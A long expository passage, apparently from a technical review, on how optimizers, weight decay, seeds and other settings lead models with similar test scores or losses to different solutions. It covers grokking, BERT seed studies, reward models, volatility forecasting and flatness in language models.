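More familiar settings had less effect. Across a grid of learning rates and weight-decay values, the algorithm occupied the equivalent of 53 to 63 percent of the layer. Seven other optimizers, including Muon, gave 47 to 61 percent. Only Nero, which adjusts the gradient separately for each neuron, gave 99 percent. Sager and colleagues explain that a neuron falls out of use when its gradient is small compared with the decay acting on it. How decay enters the update can therefore matter more than its strength. In a language model with 30 million parameters, Adam with decay mixed into the gradient left 24 percent of the examined units nearly unused, while AdamW left 0.9 percent.

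Some other learning rules produced networks that fitted every training example but never learned to add. One such rule kept only the sign of each gradient entry before passing it to Adam. After 15,000 passes, the network's test accuracy was still near zero, although networks trained with ordinary Adam learned to add from the same kind of data. The learning rule can therefore determine whether a network that fits its training data has learned the task, though an ordinary held-out test would reveal this failure immediately.

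### Grokking and the efficiency of circuits

A network trained with ordinary Adam also memorises the examples at first. Its training accuracy reaches 100 percent while its test accuracy stays near zero, and the test accuracy rises only much later. Researchers call this late switch from memorising to generalising "grokking".

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to competition between two kinds of circuit (internal mechanisms that produce the output). A memorising circuit stores the training answers, and a generalising circuit computes the rule. Both can classify every training example correctly. The paper calls a circuit efficient if it produces large scores for the right answers with small parameters.

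Suppose that, to produce the same scores, the memorising circuit needs parameters of norm 2 and the generalising circuit needs norm 1. Their ordinary losses on the training data are then equal, but the squared penalty from weight decay is four times as large for the memorising circuit. Training therefore favours the generalising circuit at any strength of decay, as with the exact fits of the two-weight model. (Varma and colleagues used AdamW, for which a squared penalty is only an approximation.)

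For the network to generalise late, the generalising circuit must be slower to learn than the memorising circuit as well as more efficient. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation with both properties, and it reproduced the delay. Test loss never fell when they made the generalising circuit less efficient, and it fell from the beginning when both circuits learned at the same speed.

The losses are equal only in the theory. In an actual run, a network's training loss continues to fall as it moves from one circuit to the other. One network in the paper had perfect training accuracy by step 200, but its training loss fell rapidly until step 1,500, and its test loss began to fall only around step 3,500. Perfect training accuracy is a loose test of whether two models fit the data equally well, because it ignores how confident their answers are.

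The theory also predicts a critical dataset size, below which memorising is more efficient and above which generalising is. A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows because it has to store something new for each added example, while a generalising circuit can handle new examples without changing.

Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers that added modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible questions:

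- *Efficiency.* To get networks that could only memorise, they trained on random labels. The parameter norm needed for a given score rose with the number of examples. In networks that had learned the rule it stayed flat.
- *Ungrokking.* They trained networks on all the questions and then continued on a subset. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell sharply, to near zero, although the networks had already learned to add.
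- *Semi-grokking.* Near the critical size, the two circuits might end up sharing the work. In 200 runs, at least six switched late to a test accuracy well short of perfect, as this possibility suggests.

The ungrokking result is strong evidence for the theory, because few people would otherwise expect a network to lose a rule by seeing fewer examples of it. But the critical size depends on more than the task. Networks that had already learned the rule kept about 70 percent test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch reached that level with about 2,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the starting point and the course of training also affect which circuit emerges.

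### Does the strength of weight decay matter?

On this account, the strength of weight decay should change how long the switch takes but not its outcome. This is consistent with the ungrokking experiment, in which Varma and colleagues plotted final test accuracy against dataset size and found that the curves for different weight decay strengths almost overlapped.

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports a similar pattern for networks trained on modular addition and multiplication together. They learned addition after about 13,000 steps with a weight decay of 1.0, after 45,000 with 0.2, and after 98,000 with 0.1. Without weight decay they never learned it. If a developer had stopped every run at 50,000 steps, the network trained with 0.2 would have learned addition, but the one trained with 0.1 would not. As in the two-weight model, the strength of weight decay can determine the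 outcome when training stops early.

Very strong weight decay can also prevent learning. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports on networks of about 12,000 parameters trained on addition modulo 10. The share of runs that grokked was 20 percent without weight decay, 27 percent at 0.01, 90 percent at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. At 1.0, average held-out accuracy never rose above 2 percent. The paper attributes this failure to excessive regularisation.

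A weight decay that is too strong for one network may be too weak for another. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that the best weight decay for a transformer trained with AdamW was 5,000 times the best value for a simpler network trained with SGD. The study used only three seeds per value and changed the optimizer and architecture together, so the gap cannot be attributed to the optimizer alone.

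Grokking can also happen without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent has an implicit bias that works in the same direction, but more slowly. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a different explanation. Like the linear classifiers in the previous section, a network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its weights, and rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can eventually stop it from learning. Weight decay prevents this by limiting the growth of the weights, but an optimizer that removes the scaling part of each update can make the network generalise sooner, even without weight decay. If this is right, weight decay helps partly by keeping training going, and when runs with and without it are compared, the run without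 it may have stalled.

A network that learns the rule may later lose it. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a network trained without weight decay that generalised, then lost that ability with further training. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy stayed at its peak. The number of training steps can therefore also change which solution a developer gets.

### Rules, cues and irrelevant inputs

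Instead of memorising, a network can rely on a misleading cue, such as the background in the bird photographs. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) compared Adam, Muon and SGD with momentum on tasks they built with known rules, misleading cues and thousands of irrelevant inputs. Each network had one hidden layer of 256 neurons and trained on 8,192 examples without weight decay.

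In one task, each example contains one of three pairs of hidden signs, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the two signs. The pairs appear in 60, 30 and 10 percent of examples. Neither sign alone gives any information about the label, so the network has to combine the two. A separate cue agrees with the label about 65 percent of the time in training but half the time in the test. Most of the 3,124 inputs are random noise.

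Muon's overall test accuracy was 86.8 percent and momentum SGD's was 85.9 percent, but on the rarest pair Muon led by 12 percentage points. Zhang and Liu then repeated the training with the weights on the background inputs frozen at their initial random values, so the noise still entered the network but the network could no longer adapt to it.

| Accuracy on the rarest pair | Ordinary training | Background weights frozen | All irrelevant inputs removed |
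|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum SGD | 55.6% | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Adam | 56.0% | 88.6% | 90.1% |
| Muon | 67.6% | 84.4% | 87.1% |

With the weights attached to the noise frozen, every optimizer improved and Muon's lead disappeared. The rule and the frequency of the pairs had not changed, so Muon's advantage must have depended on those weights and not simply on a better ability to learn rare rules. But freezing also fixed about 97 percent of the network's parameters, so Zhang and Liu call for a control that freezes an equal number of other weights.

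The gap shrank by 12 to 13 points in all three reported seeds, so one lucky run does not explain the effect. However, three seeds give a poor estimate of how much the effect varies, and they all come from one artificial task.

The compared models also had unequal losses. Zhang and Liu chose the learning rate and stopping point separately for each optimizer and condition, based on validation accuracy. The Muon networks were far more overconfident when wrong, with an average test loss of 48, compared with 0.6 for momentum SGD. The experiment shows that optimizers can lead to different behaviour under the same selection procedure, but not that the choice of optimizer decides between equally good fits.

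In another task, the label is the majority vote of 17 signs. A single stronger cue agrees with the label about 90 percent of the time in training and half the time in the test. On test examples where the cue was wrong, momentum SGD was right 36 percent of the time, Adam 38 percent and Muon 25 percent. When the cue was removed from training, all three reached about 80 percent overall, so each could learn the rule. Muon relied most on the misleading cue in this task, although it was slightly the least sensitive to it in the task with pairs.

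According to Zhang and Liu, *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva et al., 2025) links Adam to richer features and decision boundaries than SGD, and tests whether this makes networks more robust to spurious cues. But in the voting task, Adam beat momentum SGD by only 0.28 points overall, and which optimizer did better varied between seeds. In the task with pairs, Adam was clearly worse overall. These results don't refute the earlier work, because the tasks differ. In one of the earlier experiments, the true rule includes a simple part that a network can learn first, whereas a single sign from one of Zhang and Liu's pairs gives no information about the label. Whether Adam helps a network avoid relying on a spurious cue seems to depend on what else the network can learn.

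Zhang and Liu come closest to a matched comparison on a task whose label is the product of several signs, with no misleading cue or added irrelevant inputs. With 11 signs, training accuracy was between 78.6 and 79.6 percent for all three optimizers. Test accuracy was 63 percent for momentum SGD, 56 percent for Adam, and 52 percent for Muon, which is barely above chance. The training accuracies are averages over an epoch in which the parameters were still changing. Muon's best learning rate was the lowest one tried, so a lower rate might have improved its results.

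### What a known rule reveals

In the task with three pairs, the rarest pair makes up a tenth of the examples, so a 12-point gap on that pair changes overall accuracy by only 1.2 points. Zhang and Liu could find the gap because they had generated the data and knew which pair each example contained. They could also calculate that the best possible accuracy with 11 signs was 99.7 percent, so the networks had failed to use available information. Someone comparing two language models by their average loss has no such records and could easily miss a large difference on a rare kind of text.

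The size and even the direction of these effects may not carry over to large models. Varma and colleagues point out that a language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and that these vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. The sharp switch in grokking depends on two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between. The small networks also see the same examples far more often. Zhong and colleagues made 20,000 passes over fewer than 3,000 examples, which gives a network much more opportunity to memorise than a few passes over a huge collection of text.

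Zhang and Liu also trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The smaller network scored 1.3 points higher with momentum SGD than with Muon, and the larger one scored 0.4 points higher. They used a single seed and did not search over learning rates. The two optimizers may have led the networks to rely on different features of the photographs, but the networks can't be compared with a known rule, because nobody can write down the full rule for recognising a cat or a truck.

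## Comparisons of models with the same test score

When researchers have no known rule to compare models against, they can still train many models to nearly the same score on ordinary held-out data, then look for other inputs on which the models differ.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy started from the same pretrained model. Only the random seed differed, which set the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

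Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on 9,815 ordinary held-out questions. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 percent of the questions.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on questions where a common shortcut fails. The shortcut is to accept any conclusion made up of words from the first sentence, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". A model that uses the shortcut gets all such questions wrong, while guessing would get half of them right. On questions that swap subject and object in this way, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

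Most of the variation was in one of the diagnostic set's six main categories, where overlapping words point to the wrong answer. Accuracy there ranged from 5 to 55 percent, but it was reasonably consistent in the other five. The seed therefore affected how heavily a copy relied on word overlap as a shortcut. No copy had fully mastered the grammar, since even the best was wrong about a third of the time on sentences whose subject and object had been swapped.

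These copies match in accuracy, not loss, and only to within 1.2 points, so the ones with slightly better ordinary scores may also have been the ones that had learned some grammar. D'Amour and colleagues checked this with a larger version of BERT, which they pretrained five times and fine-tuned 20 times from each result. Ordinary accuracy again stayed within about a point. Its rank correlation with accuracy on the diagnostic set was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero, so picking the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped to find one that did well on the diagnostic set.

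### Stress tests on images and text

That check was part of a broader set of experiments in which D'Amour and colleagues retrained models for several applications and confirmed that their ordinary scores were close. They then ran stress tests, which evaluate models on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour, and looked for variation in the results that was large, not predicted by ordinary scores, and too systematic to be chance.

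The 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers from the first section differed only in seed. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. With changes in brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A larger classifier, pretrained on a far bigger collection of images, was more accurate on every test. Accuracy across its 30 versions still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

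In a second case, D'Amour and colleagues tested for gender stereotypes. They fine-tuned the five pretrained BERT models to rate how similar two sentences are, again with 20 seeds each. The ratings of all 100 models correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test compared a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". For each occupation, the researchers calculated how much more similar the model rated its sentence to the one about a woman than to the one about a man, then correlated the result with the actual share of women in that occupation in the United States. A model that ignored gender would show no correlation. The 100 models had correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

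The same models, fine-tuned to work out whom a pronoun refers to, all scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent, but their gender correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On this task, models that shared a pretraining run tended to have similar correlations. Pretraining can determine part of a model's behaviour before fine-tuning begins, so a developer who reruns only the fine-tuning will see only some of the possible outcomes.

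### Reward models

Differences between models matter more when a developer uses one model to train another. A reward model scores a language model's responses by how much people would probably prefer them, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. That training changes the responses, so the reward model ends up scoring text unlike the text it was trained on.

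Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained a model with five seeds and fine-tuned each result with five more, which gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4 percent accuracy in predicting which of two summaries people preferred, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For answers from a digital assistant, the figures were 69.2 percent and 0.6 points.

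Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether the reward models favoured the same outputs by generating several responses to a prompt and having a reward model choose the best. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time, on both tasks and at all three model sizes. The other reward models also gave the chosen response a lower score than the model that chose it did. The gap was much smaller for models from its own pretraining run, which suggests they shared some of its mistakes.

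The reward models differed only in seed, but their differences carried over to the language models trained with them. Eisenstein and colleagues used individual reward models to train language models to write summaries, and regularly used all the reward models to rank samples of the output. The rankings agreed less as training went on. Each language model had become closely fitted to the preferences of the reward model that trained it. Agreement fell furthest when the KL penalty, a hyperparameter that keeps a language model near its starting point, was weak.

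(The pretraining seed also determined which sample of a large text collection each model saw. The five pretraining runs therefore did not use exactly the same data, and some of the disagreement may come from that.)

Summaries selected using five reward models from different pretraining runs beat those of the original language model 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for five reward models from one pretraining run and 85.3 percent for a single reward model. But combining them did not remove errors that most or all of the models shared. About 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers in the preference data contained lists, but after training with the combined reward model, about half of answers did. Rerunning with new seeds cannot expose a mistake that every run makes, so variation between seeds is likely to understate how many different models would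 fit the data.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same hyperparameters and found that they gave widely different scores to a single factual answer about the creators of Superman. Raw scores overstate the problem, though. In the usual method, the probability that people prefer response B to response A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

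P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)),

where r is the reward and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt leaves the training loss exactly unchanged. It also leaves every choice between responses unchanged, so two reward models can disagree about the score of one answer and still agree about which answer is best. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to their training objective to remove this freedom.

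The second experiment by Banerjee and colleagues is more informative because it measures the effect on trained models. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, in the standard way and another 80 with a modified KL penalty that was stronger wherever the ten reward models disagreed. They then scored the results with a larger reward model. The average reward was 0.31 for the standard method and 0.34 for the modified one, a gap small enough to be chance. However, 29 percent of the standard copies did worse than the original GPT-2, compared with 5 percent of the copies trained with the modified penalty. Changing this setting was therefore associated with a large difference in how often training made the model worse, which the average rewards did not show.

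### How much of the variation is noise

Small differences between runs can also mean very little. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs from the previous section, changing only the seed. Average accuracy on 10,000 test images was 94.42 percent, and the highest- and lowest-scoring runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. From that gap, a developer might reasonably conclude that some of the classifiers were better than others.

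Jordan divided the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their good scores were almost entirely luck. Mistakes on different images were also nearly independent. For example, 36.2 percent of runs classified one image correctly, and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97 percent of runs would be expected to get both right, and 21.83 percent did.

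Jordan used such figures to estimate how much the classifiers would differ on an unlimited supply of similar photographs. The estimated variance was about 20 times smaller than on the test set, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 points.

This result covers average accuracy on data from the same source. The classifiers are not interchangeable, since they split roughly one to two on the first image above. Jordan also reports two exceptions. Runs differed in real quality when training was unstable, as it can be when developers fine-tune the larger version of BERT, and when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. As Jordan raised the learning rate, real differences between runs appeared at the point where average accuracy began to fall.

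The stress tests fall under the second exception, and D'Amour and colleagues had found a similar pattern. They compared the spread in accuracy among their 50 image classifiers with the spread expected if mistakes were distributed among the models at random. The two were similar on ordinary photographs, but the actual spread was clearly larger on photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. Ten skin-condition classifiers also varied in accuracy on two of the skin types, but for one of those types the variation was consistent with chance.

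Jordan's finding therefore strengthens the case that these models were tied on ordinary data, because much of the small gap between their scores was probably noise. Small differences on small diagnostic sets may also be noise, but the range from 0 to 66 percent among the BERT models is far too wide for noise to explain.

### Seeds and settings

Apart from the modified KL penalty, the comparisons so far mostly varied seeds. D'Amour and colleagues also varied a network component in a study of kidney injury, but that is part of the architecture. Experiments with seeds show that one set of hyperparameters can produce models that behave differently, but not that changing a hyperparameter would make any of those behaviours more common. If McCoy and colleagues had repeated their experiment at half the learning rate and again found accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 66 percent, the learning rate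 would have had no influence on the shortcut.

To show that a hyperparameter affects which solution training reaches, researchers have to vary it and find a larger difference between the resulting models than between repeat runs with the same value.

In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), Naganuma and colleagues trained more than 20,000 image and text classifiers with different optimizers and a wide range of other hyperparameters, then tested them on data that differed from the training data. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam did worse on these data than SGD, with or without momentum, even though performance on ordinary held-out data showed no significant difference. This is evidence that the choice of optimizer can matter even when ordinary held-out tests don't reveal a difference. However, as the first section explained, the lack of a significant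 difference is only weak evidence that models perform equally well, and models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

### Twelve ways to forecast volatility

Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, compared the predictions themselves. Their models forecast how much a stock's price would fluctuate the next day from its fluctuations over the past 100 days. The data covered S&P 500 companies from 2000 to 2024. They paired each of four kinds of network (a plain multilayer network, a convolutional network, a recurrent LSTM and a transformer) with each of three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon). For each of the 12 pairs, they tuned the learning rate and weight decay, then trained the model with 13 seeds. They tested every model on the same 564,795 held-out observations, all from May 2020 or later.

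Ten of the 12 pairs of network and optimizer had mean errors between 0.5747 and 0.5783, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average. The other two, the convolutional network and the LSTM trained with SGD, had mean errors of about 0.59 and varied more from run to run. A simple linear formula based on weekly, monthly and quarterly averages had an error of 0.5671, lower than the mean error of any pair.

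Cortesi and colleagues used two kinds of test to check whether the models were tied. With a conventional test, they found a difference in mean error in only seven of the 66 possible comparisons. Since failing to find a difference does not establish a tie, they also tested whether the gap was reliably smaller than a chosen limit. It was in ten of the 66 comparisons with a limit of 0.003, in 31 with a limit of 0.005 (just under 1 percent of the typical score), and in 45 with a limit of 0.01. They had not fixed a limit in advance, so readers have to decide which one is small enough.

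The measure of disagreement between two models was the square root of the average squared difference between their predictions across observations. It is in the same units as the forecast error, which was typically about 0.627.

Close scores only weakly limit the distance between two models' predictions. Suppose two models have equal mean squared error and their predictions are 0.063 apart, a tenth of the typical error. Averaging the two forecasts would lower the mean squared error by a quarter of the squared distance, or only 0.25 percent, so a disagreement of this size has little effect on the score.

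### Repeat runs as a yardstick

Two runs with different seeds also disagree, so a distance between an Adam model and a Muon model means little by itself. Cortesi and colleagues divided the average distance between models trained with different optimizers by the average distance between repeat runs:

R = C / ((W₁ + W₂)/2).

Here C is the average distance between a model trained with the first optimizer and one trained with the second, and W₁ and W₂ are the average distances between repeat runs with each optimizer. If changing the optimizer had no more effect than changing the seed, R would be about 1.

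For the plain network, repeat runs with Adam were 0.0400 apart, repeat runs with Muon were 0.0119 apart, and an Adam run and a Muon run were 0.0539 apart. Dividing the third figure by the average of the first two, 0.02595, gives an R of 2.08. For the same two optimizers, R was 1.38 in the convolutional network, 1.39 in the LSTM and 1.13 in the transformer.

A ratio of 1.4 is a larger difference than it may sound, because repeat runs scatter around their optimizer's average prediction, and this scatter adds to every distance, including those between optimizers. Squared distances from independent sources add up, so if the scatter is the same for both optimizers, a ratio of √2, or about 1.4, means that their average predictions are as far apart as two repeat runs. By the same calculation, the transformer's ratio of 1.13 corresponds to about half that distance.

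The plain network's 2.08 is partly due to Muon's unusually consistent runs, which lower the denominator. Cortesi and colleagues therefore also divided C by the larger of W₁ and W₂, which reduces the plain network's ratio to 1.35. This stricter ratio was above 1 in nine of the 12 comparisons of two optimizers within one type of network, but clearly above 1 in only four, given the uncertainty from having 13 seeds. In the LSTM, Adam and SGD models were closer to each other than repeat SGD runs were.

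### The same starting weights and the same data order

Cortesi and colleagues then removed the random differences between the runs they compared. They trained each of the 12 pairs from three sets of initial weights. Within each type of network, all three optimizers started from the same weights and received the data in the same order.

Starting both runs identically does not by itself make this a fair test, because training can amplify tiny differences. According to Jordan, Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single bit of the initial parameters could make two runs disagree as much as runs with different seeds. Any change to the optimizer might have the same effect, even if neither optimizer favors one kind of solution. The distance between models trained with different optimizers therefore still has to exceed the distance between repeat runs, which in this experiment started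 from different weights but shared the data order.

| Network | Optimizers | Gap in typical error | Distance between optimizers | Distance between repeat runs (larger of the two) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | SGD and Adam | 0.00002 | 0.059 | 0.018 | 3.3 |
| Plain | Adam and Muon | 0.00153 | 0.055 | 0.007 | 7.8 |
| Convolutional | Adam and Muon | 0.00384 | 0.079 | 0.044 | 1.8 |
| LSTM | Adam and Muon | 0.00352 | 0.082 | 0.062 | 1.3 |
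| Transformer | Adam and Muon | 0.00025 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 1.0 |

In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the ratio was at least 1.3. The exception was the comparison between Adam and Muon on the transformer, where switching optimizers changed the predictions about as much as changing the initial weights did. Transformers trained with SGD differed more from those trained with Adam or Muon, with ratios of 1.7 and 1.6. The exception matters because most language models are transformers trained with AdamW or Muon, but the transformer in this experiment had only two layers and learned to forecast stock volatility, so the result may not carry over.

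The two models in the first row of the table are the closest to an exact tie. Their typical errors differed by 0.00002, but their predictions differed by almost 3,000 times that much.

The ratio in the second row rose to 7.8 because repeat runs were much more alike than in the earlier experiment, presumably from seeing the data in the same order. The distance between Adam and Muon in the plain network barely changed, at 0.055 in this experiment and 0.054 in the earlier one. Most developers shuffle their data differently in each run, so the earlier ratios are a better guide to what they would notice. Three sets of initial weights are also too few to estimate the ratios precisely.

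### What the optimizers changed

Each optimizer used its own learning rate, weight decay and, in one case, number of passes through the data. In the plain network, the tuned weight decay was 0.01 for Adam and 0.91 for Muon. The experiment therefore compares each optimizer together with its tuned settings. This reflects a realistic choice for a developer, but it can't separate the effect of the update rule from that of the weight decay.

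The models' errors also differed more on the training data than on the held-out data, where they were nearly equal. The LSTM's final training mean squared error was 0.455 with SGD and 0.439 with Muon, so the Muon solution was better by the training objective.

Cortesi and colleagues estimated how much each of the past 100 days contributed to a forecast. LSTMs trained with Adam relied more on the most recent days, while those trained with Muon also gave weight to a band of days further back. How the convolutional networks responded to a sudden large fluctuation also depended on the optimizer.

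One smaller experiment kept the optimizer fixed and changed other settings. A plain network already trained with SGD was trained for 20 more passes in three ways: with the same settings, with a tenth of the learning rate, and with twice the batch size. Compared with the unchanged run, cutting the learning rate moved the predictions by 0.055, about as far as switching from Adam to Muon had, and doubling the batch size moved them by 0.024. With the lower learning rate, sharpness rose from about 29 to 85, consistent with the stability limit in the section on mathematics. Training error also fell from 0.441 to 0.432, so this was not a comparison of models that fit the training data equally well. Many of the runs with Adam and Muon showed a weaker or different response.

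### The effect on portfolios

Investors may care less about a forecast than about the trades it leads to. Cortesi and colleagues used one model from each of the 12 pairs to rank stocks daily by predicted volatility, divided the ranking into fifths and put the same amount of money into each stock in a fifth. They measured turnover, the share of the portfolio that changes from one day to the next.

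In the held-out period, the portfolio of the most volatile stocks had a daily turnover of 16.5 percent with the plain network trained by SGD and 10.7 percent with the one trained by Muon. The ratio of average return to volatility was 0.849 with SGD and 0.850 with Muon. The SGD model required about 50 percent more trading for nearly the same ratio, before trading costs. The paper's headline figure, a difference in turnover of up to 58 percent, comes from the whole period since 2000, most of which the models had trained on. Across all 12 models, the figure for the held-out period is nearly the same, at 57 percent.

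The optimizer that led to the least trading depended on the architecture. Turnover was lowest with Muon in the plain network and with SGD in the convolutional network and the LSTM, while the choice made little difference in the transformer. A developer could not have predicted this pattern from the forecast errors or from a general rule about optimizers.

The portfolio comparison used only one model for each pair of architecture and optimizer, so it does not show how much turnover would have changed with a new seed. This makes it less convincing than the rest of the study, which measured the variation between repeat runs. Muon's low turnover in the plain network is probably not just luck, since repeat runs of that pair gave very similar predictions. For the LSTM trained with SGD, whose repeat runs differed most, another seed might have produced a noticeably different portfolio.

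## Language models with similar pretraining loss

A language model's pretraining loss cannot fall to zero, because the surrounding text rarely determines which word belongs in a gap. Nobody knows how low the loss could go on real text. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by generating text from sources whose probabilities they could calculate: a random grammar, a simpler process with hidden states, and an existing language model restricted to 2,000 common tokens. They could then train models almost to the lowest possible loss, where all of them assign nearly the same probabilities to a missing token.

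To find out what else the models had learned, Liu and colleagues froze each one and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations. With the random grammar, for example, the classifier had to identify the grammatical category of part of a sentence.

### Three ways to reach the same loss

Liu and colleagues found differences between models with nearly equal loss in three situations:

- *Longer training.* After the loss had levelled off, accuracy on these tasks kept rising, by 1.6 points with the grammar and 4.0 with the hidden-state process.
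- *Larger models.* Among models with the same loss, larger ones did better by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points on the three kinds of text.
- *A different training objective.* They gave one model an extra objective, meant to make its representations less useful without raising its loss. Its loss was 3.206, compared with 3.204 for an ordinary model of the same size (235 million parameters) and a possible minimum of 3.196. Its accuracy on two grammar tasks was 83.1 and 42.3 percent, while the ordinary model scored 89.9 and 49.2 percent.

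They also tested a hypothetical lookup table whose internal representation is the list of correct probabilities. Its loss is perfect by construction, but it scored only 71.2 and 39.7 percent. A model can therefore predict text perfectly without representing the grammar in a form that a simple classifier can use.

A gap of 0.002 in pretraining loss is a very close match. But the extra objective was designed to damage the model, so the result shows that such models are possible, not that a developer would get one by changing an ordinary setting. Training for longer is closer to a choice a developer would normally make.

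In all three situations, the better model was also flatter. Liu and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss summed over all directions, whereas the sharpness in the section on mathematics was the curvature in the steepest direction alone. The total curvature was 8.0 for the ordinary model and 19.3 for the sabotaged one.

Their explanation is that random batches keep pushing the parameters even at the lowest loss, because each word remains partly unpredictable. At such a minimum, the pushes are strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, and the parameters gradually drift towards flatter regions. Liu and colleagues proved this for SGD with a very small learning rate, but trained their models with AdamW.

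An artificial language of brackets shows why a flat solution might be more useful. Every sentence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the model must fill in a missing one. One network solves the task by counting with two neurons. Another combines many random features whose contributions largely cancel out. Both have zero loss, but the cancellation makes the second network sharper. Liu and colleagues proved that the flattest network learns features that transfer to counting the imbalance in arbitrary strings of brackets. Nobody has proved anything similar for ordinary language. In Kamber and Parhi's recurrent networks, the flatter solutions were the ones that failed on long sequences.

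### Flatness after fine-tuning

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested whether flatness helps a developer choose fine-tuning settings. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks from business customers. They varied the learning rate and batch size, used both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and had another language model grade the 224 results.

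Held-out loss predicted the grades fairly well. Its rank correlation with quality ranged from −0.38 to −0.88 across the four combinations of model and method. Curvature was a weaker predictor in all four, and in one of them the sharper models did better. O'Neill and colleagues concluded that adding flatness does not reliably improve predictions based on loss.

They also point out that this result does not contradict Liu and colleagues, who held pretraining loss fixed and tested how well the models transferred to other tasks. The fine-tuning study let the loss vary and graded each model on the task it had just learned. When O'Neill and colleagues compared only pairs whose losses were within 0.01 of each other, they found a weak effect that the overall correlation had partly hidden. The flatter model got the higher grade in 57 to 77 percent of pairs, depending on the group.

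Flatness was more informative about the general abilities a model kept. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each of four tasks with AdamW and with Muon, then ran IFEval, a test of whether a model follows general instructions. Muon's loss was at most 0.012 lower, and the task grades were about equal. The Muon models were flatter on all four tasks and scored higher on IFEval, by an average of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is suggestive, but there were only eight models with one run each, and Muon may preserve instruction-following for a reason other than flatness.

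Model size can also create a misleading correlation. Among nine models that had not yet been fine-tuned, the correlation between curvature per parameter and quality was −0.90, but only about −0.15 after adjusting for size. Size could also distort Liu and colleagues' comparison of larger and smaller models, though not the comparison between their two models with 235 million parameters. Overall, flatness looks more useful for predicting how a model will respond to further training, or what it will retain, than how well it does the task it has just learned.

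### Learning and forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on a new task usually weakens some of its earlier abilities. A higher fine-tuning learning rate often increases both learning and forgetting, so comparing base models on one run each is unreliable. Researchers instead fine-tune each base model many times and record each run's loss on the new task and on pretraining text. The learning-forgetting frontier is the set of runs that no other run from the same base model beats on both losses.

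Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Fine-tuning learning rate | Model A, new task | Model A, pretraining text | Model B, new task | Model B, pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.80 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 2.95 |
| Low | 2.40 | 3.05 | 2.40 | 3.10 |
| Medium | 2.10 | 3.15 | 2.10 | 3.30 |
| High | 2.00 | 3.40 | 2.00 | 3.70 |
| Very high | 2.05 | 3.90 | 2.05 | 4.30 |

The runs at the very high rate are not on either frontier, because the high rate gives lower losses on both kinds of text. Model A has the better frontier, because it has the lower loss on pretraining text for any given loss on the new task, even though model B looks better before fine-tuning.

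These measurements cover adaptation and forgetting. They don't measure a model's goals, and two models with identical frontiers could still pursue different ones.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, connect forgetting to sharpness with an approximation:

increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ · d² · κ,

where d is the distance the parameters move during fine-tuning and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction. If two models move equally far, the one with twice the curvature should forget twice as much. In their tests, the approximation usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, especially for models pretrained on a lot of data.

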